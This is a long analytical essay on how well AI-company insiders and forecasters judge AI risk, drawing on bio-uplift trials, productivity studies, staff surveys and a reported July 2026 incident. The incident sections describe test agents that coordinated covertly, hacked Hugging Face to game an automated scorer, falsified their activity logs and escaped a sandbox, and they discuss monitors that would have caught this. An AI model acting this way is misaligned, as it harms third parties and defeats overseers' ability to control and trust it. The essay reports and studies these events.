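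Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is less trustworthy because they devised it after the main one was inconclusive, but other results also suggest that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate for nearly every intermediate step. Most likely, mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help, and a very large effect would probably have appeared in the results.

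The trial's funders might have preferred a particular outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, as one of them. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design, and the blind judging would have made it hard for anyone to bias the result.

The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. The trial did not test people who already had training, whom AI might help more.

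### Forecasts made before the result

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median forecasts with the results. The table also includes the success rates that the trial team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. Its last column divides each figure with AI by the corresponding figure without it.

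| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. This result is consistent with the view that forecasting skill matters, but there were few virologists, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the usual level. Parry and colleagues found that the groups stayed in the same order more than three-quarters of the time when they repeatedly resampled the data, but they decline to draw a firm conclusion from a single noisy comparison.

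The virologists were most wrong about how beginners would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed, but about one in fifteen did. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, which is close to the statistical model's estimate of 1.32 times for the three core tasks. The superforecasters expected AI to double the rate. These forecast ratios are a crude measure of what individuals believed, because they come from dividing one median by another. In percentage points, the virologists expected slightly more from AI than the superforecasters did (10 points against 8). Still, the superforecasters were more accurate mainly because they better predicted how beginners would do without AI, which is hardly evidence that they understood AI better.

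Perhaps people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it was to learn. The trial team, which had consulted experts and run pilots, was also far too optimistic about the core tasks as a whole. But beginners were much better than the team had expected at growing cells, a task it had thought depended heavily on skills usually learned from a mentor.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants using AI came to think that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This change bears on technical familiarity because, in this one setting, hands-on use of AI made people less impressed with it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

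### From laboratory success to the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked the 77 forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18 percent. As in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on a question that could be scored had little relation to how worried they were.

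Forecasters changed their estimates slightly after learning the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, forecasters gave a median risk estimate of 0.7 percent. Most of the disagreement appears to be about what happens outside the laboratory, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic and whether anyone would stop them.

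The first of these medians is puzzling. In the earlier study, experts estimated that the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists. By the time of the later survey, AI had matched them, and the new question counted more kinds of disaster, yet the median was again 0.3 percent. Different people took part, and some may not have known about o3's score. Or experts may be less alarmed by a capability once it has arrived and nothing has happened than they were when it was hypothetical. I find the last explanation plausible enough to doubt the 1.5 percent figure, and so to doubt how much a better forecast of AI progress would have justified raising the original estimate.

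### Bad advice or lack of hands-on skill?

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. If so, better models might not help beginners much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from SecureBio and RAND, tested that explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

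The reanalysis looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method, which requires only a computer, before doing any lab work. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggests that the other 44 failed at the lab work. But many had asked for both right and wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that they later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the lab work was as high as 41 percent, not 21.

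Poor advice from the models therefore explains part of the shortfall. It could also explain why the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group on this task, 16 percent against 18 percent. The 41 percent is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have done the manual work more carefully, and those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This makes a larger effect in a new trial more likely but doesn't measure that effect, because a beginner must still ask the questions, understand the answers and carry them out. The 65 forecasters who took the second survey knew the trial's result but did not have this analysis. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and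 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts could underestimate AI progress by as much as the earlier forecasts of the virology test did.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based biology tasks. An AI engineer who saw such scores would have been right about what models can answer, unlike the biologists in the July 2025 study. But she would have overestimated how much mid-2025 models helped if she had assumed that beginners could turn those answers into laboratory results. Nobody asked a group of AI developers to predict the trial's results, so it is unknown how many would have made that mistake.

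Trials are slow, so their results lag behind the newest models. The trial's co-author reports for METR that companies launched four frontier models while the trial ran, and that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check the apparent results of cheaper tests. Until then, developers will know before outsiders what the newest models can answer, but they will have no better evidence than outsiders about what beginners can do with those answers.

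### How developers classify their models

Developers have to act before such evidence exists. In its system card for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI says it treats both models as "High" in biological and chemical capability. That level triggers extra safeguards and is below the top level, "Critical". A specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, also met the threshold for High but not Critical in OpenAI's own evaluations.

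A classification like this can be a precaution rather than a prediction that the model will help someone make a weapon. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied the High level while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model met that level. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) similarly says that the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* reports OpenAI's argument that waiting for a biological attack before settling on safeguards would be unacceptable.

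The trial included Claude Opus 4 and found no significant benefit to beginners on its main measure. This doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the trial could not rule out a doubling of success, and a precaution can be sensible even when the probability of harm is low. But the result does mean that a policymaker shouldn't treat the label "High" as an insider's estimate that the danger is probable.

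Outside groups have checked parts of these judgements. At OpenAI's invitation, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release on harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99 percent of the safe questions properly but refused only 66 percent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. The July 2025 experts assumed working safeguards when they lowered their estimate to 0.4 percent, so this gap matters to anyone relying on that figure.

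It is also easier for a model to refuse a plain request than to resist a determined user. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaking in its assessment of other OpenAI models, and it concluded that their potential to help expert actors plan remained a critical concern. The novice trial did not measure how much models help experts.

Two evaluations of GPT-6.2 Astra go beyond questions and answers, though neither involved a person doing laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one by an outside group, Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself in simulation. OpenAI ran the other internally, asking the model to predict the results of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so it could not have memorised the results.

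Safeguards can also change after outside testing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same questions on different days, so the organisation now repeats its 542-question test regularly. Between 6 October and 5 November, most models' scores held steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of harmless questions to about 57 percent.

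Some of the people and money behind such checks come from the AI industry. Zhang, who worked at Scale AI when the novice study came out in February 2026, has worked at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The same article describes a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, meant partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is giving it £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

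## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work

AI companies also try to judge when their models will begin to speed up AI research. Anthropic gives two reasons for doing this in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. AI that greatly accelerated its own development could advance too quickly for the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk. A model able to do an AI researcher's job could probably also do dangerous research in other fields.

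Anthropic's safety policy therefore set two thresholds that each call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the first when it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the second when it dramatically accelerates AI progress. Staff impressions are part of the evidence on whether a model has reached either threshold, so mistaken impressions could lead to a wrong judgment about safety. Studies of programmers offer indirect evidence of how reliable such impressions are, because they show whether people who use AI in their daily work can tell how much faster it makes them.

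### A trial with 16 developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were listed before the toss, writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not inflate the measured benefit of AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with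 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

METR also described the experiment to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. The table's last column applies each figure to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time | An hour's task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, before the result | 39% less | 37 minutes |
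| Machine-learning experts, before the result | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. But the interval includes only slowdowns, and every group estimated a speedup. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier companies, were no more accurate than the economists, so research skill gave them no visible advantage. The developers came closer than either group, perhaps because they knew the code, but their estimates hardly changed after weeks of using the tools.

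The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The measured slowdown is out of date because companies have replaced those models several times. Even in 2025, Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other kinds of programming. The developers in their trial knew their projects so well that AI could add little to what they knew, but someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. Earlier experiments with artificial programming exercises had found speed-ups of 21 and 56 percent. The trial is still useful as one of the few studies that measured both perceived and actual speed-up in the same people.

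### Why they did not notice

A speed-up is a ratio:

time the task would have taken without AI / time it took with AI.

A developer who uses AI on a task sees only how long it takes with AI. Nobody does the same task twice from scratch, so the developer has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. The developers in the trial worked both with and without AI, but on different tasks. Each completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks varied a good deal in length. Even a developer who kept careful notes would have struggled to detect a 19 percent difference in completion time.

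Saved effort is easier to notice than saved time. A programmer knows when she has not had to type a function or look up a command. METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and found that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They instead spent time writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and, somewhat more than when working without AI, doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Checking and waiting may feel easier than writing code, but they still add to the time a task takes.

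Developers can also overestimate how long a task would have taken without AI. In the tasks with AI, they produced 47 percent more lines of code per hour of forecast work than in the tasks without it. A developer who looks at the longer code may estimate how long it would have taken to write by hand, even though she would have written less code without AI.

This account fits the recordings, though the trial did not test it directly. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions. Some developers said that AI made the work easier, but the evidence was unclear on whether they accepted slower progress for that reason. With 16 developers, the trial could not show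 how much each cause contributed.

### A follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The design had stopped working by the time METR (2026) published the results. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no change, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger than these estimates.

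METR's trial required developers to do half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. Those who expected the most from AI therefore tended to stay out. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

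Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four. The average saving is (6 × 5 + 4 × 50) / 10 = 23 percent, but if she submits only the first six, the trial will measure 5 percent. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for differences between tasks and developers. It estimated speed-ups of between 5 and 25 percent depending on the context, under assumptions that its author deliberately chose to favour high values.

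Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, and could no longer say how long a single task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, tasks that the researchers choose, and designs in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop people from picking tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part.

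The refusals show that developers value AI, but they don't measure how much time it saves. Developers may value it because it saves time or because it makes the day less tiring. People seldom insist on a tool that wastes their time, but the developers in early 2025 also liked their tools, and many kept using Cursor.

### Doing things faster and doing more that matters

An accurate estimate of time saved can still overstate what a worker gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

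AI can speed up people's tasks by more than it increases the value of their work, because it changes which tasks they choose. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data. Suppose the dashboard takes her one hour of an eight-hour day and would have taken ten hours by hand, and AI does not affect her other seven hours. She has done 17 hours' worth of tasks in eight, so by that measure she is more than twice as fast. But she would never have built the dashboard without AI. If it is worth as much to her project as two hours of her ordinary work, the day was worth nine ordinary hours instead of eight, a gain of one-eighth.

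These answers are impressions too, and METR has reasons to think the largest are inflated. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

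METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their sense of being faster, they may now distrust it too much, or their work may suit AI less. METR weakly favours the first explanation. If this is right, knowing about the measurement error corrected people's estimates in a way that using the tools did not, since respondents who used AI more, and had used it for longer, reported larger gains. But heavy users may really gain more, and the survey can't distinguish real gains from overestimates.

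### Staff surveys in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic used to rely mainly on automated tests to show that a model was below its first research threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the limits the company had set for those tests, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 technical staff. Most were among the 30 employees who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, most heavily. They spent more than two hours testing the new model on their own research.

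Under Anthropic's rule, the survey would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. No participant thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement with significant caveats. The median estimated boost was 100 percent, or twofold, and the mean was 220 percent.

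How strict a threefold limit is depends on whether people are estimating speed or value. METR's respondents later gave a median estimate of exactly threefold for speed, but a much lower one for value. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about speed and count tasks they would not have done without AI. If so, a model could exceed the limit without making anyone three times as useful.

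In February 2026, Anthropic reported that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule the threshold out for Claude Opus 4.6, and that it had based its decision primarily on the survey answers of 16 staff. This time it deliberately included people who were not heavy users. It asked whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher.

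Eleven said that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Several of the five who said it was likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. The median productivity estimate was again 100 percent, and estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

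METR (2026) examined this evidence with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. It found that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". The accurate result was therefore fifteen "no" answers and one missing answer.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes more serious problems with the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50 percent". Someone who saw a 45 percent chance of replacement would have ticked the same box as someone who saw no chance, so even sixteen sincere negative answers could not show that the chance was very low. Staff were also told at the start of the survey that their answers would be a main input to the decision, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities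 "we don't expect to see".

Contacting only the people who gave alarming answers causes a further bias. If staff misread the question in both directions, checking only the alarming answers will always make the model look less capable. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in a small survey of colleagues.

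METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of this model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests, and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of science. The staff were probably right, then, but a reader who had only the survey would have had little reason to believe them. (Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, although it made no redactions.)

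These surveys could make a model seem more or less powerful than it is. Developers' feeling of working faster makes it seem more powerful, while the wording and the February follow-up made it seem less powerful. The company also has commercial motives to err in either direction. Correcting insiders' answers by a fixed amount, on the assumption that they always exaggerate, would therefore be a mistake.

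### When faster staff do not mean faster progress

The threshold for dramatic acceleration concerns the progress of the whole field or company, which can grow much more slowly than individuals' output. Anthropic polled 130 staff about its Mythos Preview model in the spring of 2026 and reported a productivity gain of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that figure could mean. On one straightforward reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as it would help to have every technical employee work four times as fast. The paper's author would expect powerful AI much sooner if that were true.

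The summary *Claude Mythos Preview* also reports a smaller staff survey on the same model, in which one person in 18 thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. The two results are compatible because a tool can make someone much faster at writing code and still be unable to decide what code to write.

Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of the work. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it four times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 days, so the team is 1.6 times as fast overall. If coding took no time at all, the team would still be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where people's capacity to review code limits the pace as Claude writes more of it. For the same reason, Amodei's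 prediction that AI would soon write nearly all code, even where it came true, is little guide to how fast research is moving.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern outside the AI companies, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised measures of coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. A developer who judged AI's effect by her own coding activity would therefore have seen a much larger gain than the increase in released software.

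Anthropic has since tried to measure the work directly rather than rely on staff impressions. Its index of research automation, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so errors in judging what counts as leading a project could make the share too high or too low. Small errors of this kind could not explain so steep a rise, but outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same projects to know how far to trust the figures.

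The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up that work. Suppose Anthropic's staff did 74 projects they would have done anyway, and Claude led 26 more that nobody would otherwise have done. The index would be 26 percent, but the company's progress would have increased only by the value of those extra projects. But if all the other projects depended on those 26, the index would understate Claude's contribution.

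Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, it states that the model is not close to substituting for its researchers and does not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 1 September, it described the effect of its newer Mythos 5.1 model on the pace of research as in line with current trends, and said METR's external testing was consistent with its assessment. This is better evidence about the threshold than the fourfold figure from the spring, because it starts from how fast the models are improving. However, someone must still estimate how fast they would have improved without AI. Individual developers face the same problem when they estimate their own speedup, and although a company has more data, it still has no control group.

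### What insiders can see directly

Insiders can still be good witnesses to what AI can do, because they can observe whether a model finished a private research task, how much help it needed and where it went wrong without imagining how the work would have gone otherwise. In the February survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise a plan when new information arrived, lost track of context in large bodies of code, and missed consequences that the tests did not cover. They also reported that it sometimes completed a week's work in less than a day with some help. An outsider with only benchmark scores could not have known most of this.

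Developers are often the only source of evidence on how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that existing benchmarks are insufficient, and says that what outsiders know about the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

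A policymaker should therefore give considerable weight to an insider's description of what a model did on a task, especially if someone else can inspect the record. An insider's claim that the model has made her three times as productive deserves less weight, because her access did not let her observe how productive she would have been without it. METR recommends that companies ask managers or people who study productivity about such gains, define "value" carefully, and use larger samples.

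Companies could also measure the effect by first giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of their research teams and making the others wait a month, while everyone kept the older models. Independent judges who did not know which teams had the new model could then compare how far their projects had advanced. Fewer staff might refuse to take part than in METR's second trial, because they would be giving up only the latest improvement and not AI altogether. The result would show how much the new model added to the old one, which a company has to know to decide whether the new model needs stronger safeguards.

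## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and what insiders knew

Developers can see directly what a model did on a private task, but only if someone reads the logs. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had the agents' logs throughout, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

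An insider's knowledge protects other people only if the insider has access to the evidence, recognizes what it means and reports it. A job at an AI company provides access, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice or report a danger. The attack offers evidence of how well people close to an AI system detect and disclose harm that has already begun, but not of how well they estimate the odds of a catastrophe decades away.

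### From the first signs to the public reports

Most of the dates below come from two documents OpenAI published on the same day, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff know of both |
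| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff know of the message board and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they repair it | The leaders handling the response do not grasp that the agents are communicating, or why it matters |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | No change |
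| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face knows that the intruder was an AI system, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI has not connected the attack with its own tests |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
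| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely source |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public knows |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public learns of the missed warnings |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not yet determined which language model the system used.

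Before the attack, OpenAI's staff had inside access and much of the evidence, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* states that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a result of models pursuing their tasks in ways it had not intended. This difference in interpretation could also explain the earlier decisions. A security engineer who finds agents exchanging messages may treat it as a network fault, close the gap and restart the test. Someone who knows the risk arguments might ask why agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were cooperating at all. Inside access may therefore be much less useful to people who don't know what to worry about, though one incident can't prove this.

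OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because by then OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring.

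The two companies made the connection by combining what they knew. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face may have had a clue to the culprit before recognising its importance.

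Hugging Face spoke first because it was the victim and had good reason to look for an intruder, not because it was a better judge of AI. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outsider could have noticed them. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, and the public knows this only because OpenAI disclosed it.

### What the outside investigators added

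OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators also revised the accepted explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face's own investigation in late July supported this explanation (Fortune, 2026). METR and Redwood Research read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days before the attack. Most joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned.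 The scorer did not actually make the check they were trying to get past.

The revised motive is more worrying than the original one of stealing test answers, because a model that tries to fool whatever checks its work could undermine the methods people use to supervise AI. However, Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

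The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases they found were obvious trials, but more careful falsification would be harder to detect, so a company with complete logs can still be wrong about what its models did.

Outsiders did not necessarily read the evidence better than OpenAI did. OpenAI called its July findings preliminary and published them a day after making the connection, while the investigators had another five weeks. In August, OpenAI also reported that many agents already had the answers and carried on because of the scorer, although it still listed looking up solutions as a main cause. METR notes that its work informed OpenAI's report, so the published accounts don't show who understood the motive first.

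### The case for the insiders

Although OpenAI's staff had missed things, only OpenAI could provide the records needed to establish what had happened. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Those records were enough to reconstruct the break-in, but they did not include the agents' reasoning, and Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were after the answers. METR and Redwood Research could correct that conclusion because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning. OpenAI staff also answered their questions and invited them back twice. The second invitation came after METR and Redwood had pointed out that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set.

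This dependence on OpenAI limited the investigation. Three people spent six days at the company's offices, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although METR says this left out nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

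The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. METR and Redwood Research therefore did not check OpenAI's account of who saw the early warnings and why the tests continued. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. The outside investigation provides good evidence about the agents' behaviour but almost none about the insiders' judgement.

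### Incidents that came out later

A company can also notice an incident and still be slow to report it. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics service during training in June. OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have told the Australian authorities about its first findings sooner. By contrast, it informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the July attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

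On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK puts the disclosed number at 27 and cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most about a third of them.

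California's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, a freedom that AI company staff have demanded in open letters. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

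Another allegation is that on 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had said in August that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the allegation is true and this alert was in that category, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing such behaviour but still did not stop it as quickly as its own rule required.

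A policymaker should take less comfort from insiders' silence when incidents often go unreported. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a company has had a serious incident this year, and then hears of none. If the public would learn of such an incident nine times in ten, she should lower her estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9 percent. If the public would learn of it only one time in three, she should lower her estimate only to 0.67 / (0.67 + 1), or 40 percent. An insider's assurance that nothing has gone wrong deserves much more weight when the company can show that someone was monitoring the models and that staff were free to report what they found.

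### An estimate of 2.5 months

One attack can't show how useful inside access is in general. In May 2026, two months before the attack, a Redwood Research author who signs as Buck tried to quantify this in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He compares taking a job at a frontier company, and learning the private information that normally comes with it, to having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know about AI some number of months from now. He then asks how far ahead the crystal ball would have to see for the two to be equally useful in making AI go well.

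His answer of 2.5 months is one researcher's guess, and he says he is not very sure of it. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he did not survey them systematically and would like someone else to do so.

The figure also depends on Buck's starting point. He talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time and hears industry rumours, so he already knows much of what an employee would learn. The same job would presumably be worth more than 2.5 months to a professor or civil servant who relies on published papers. But an employee learns mainly about one company, and not everything about that one. Buck thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

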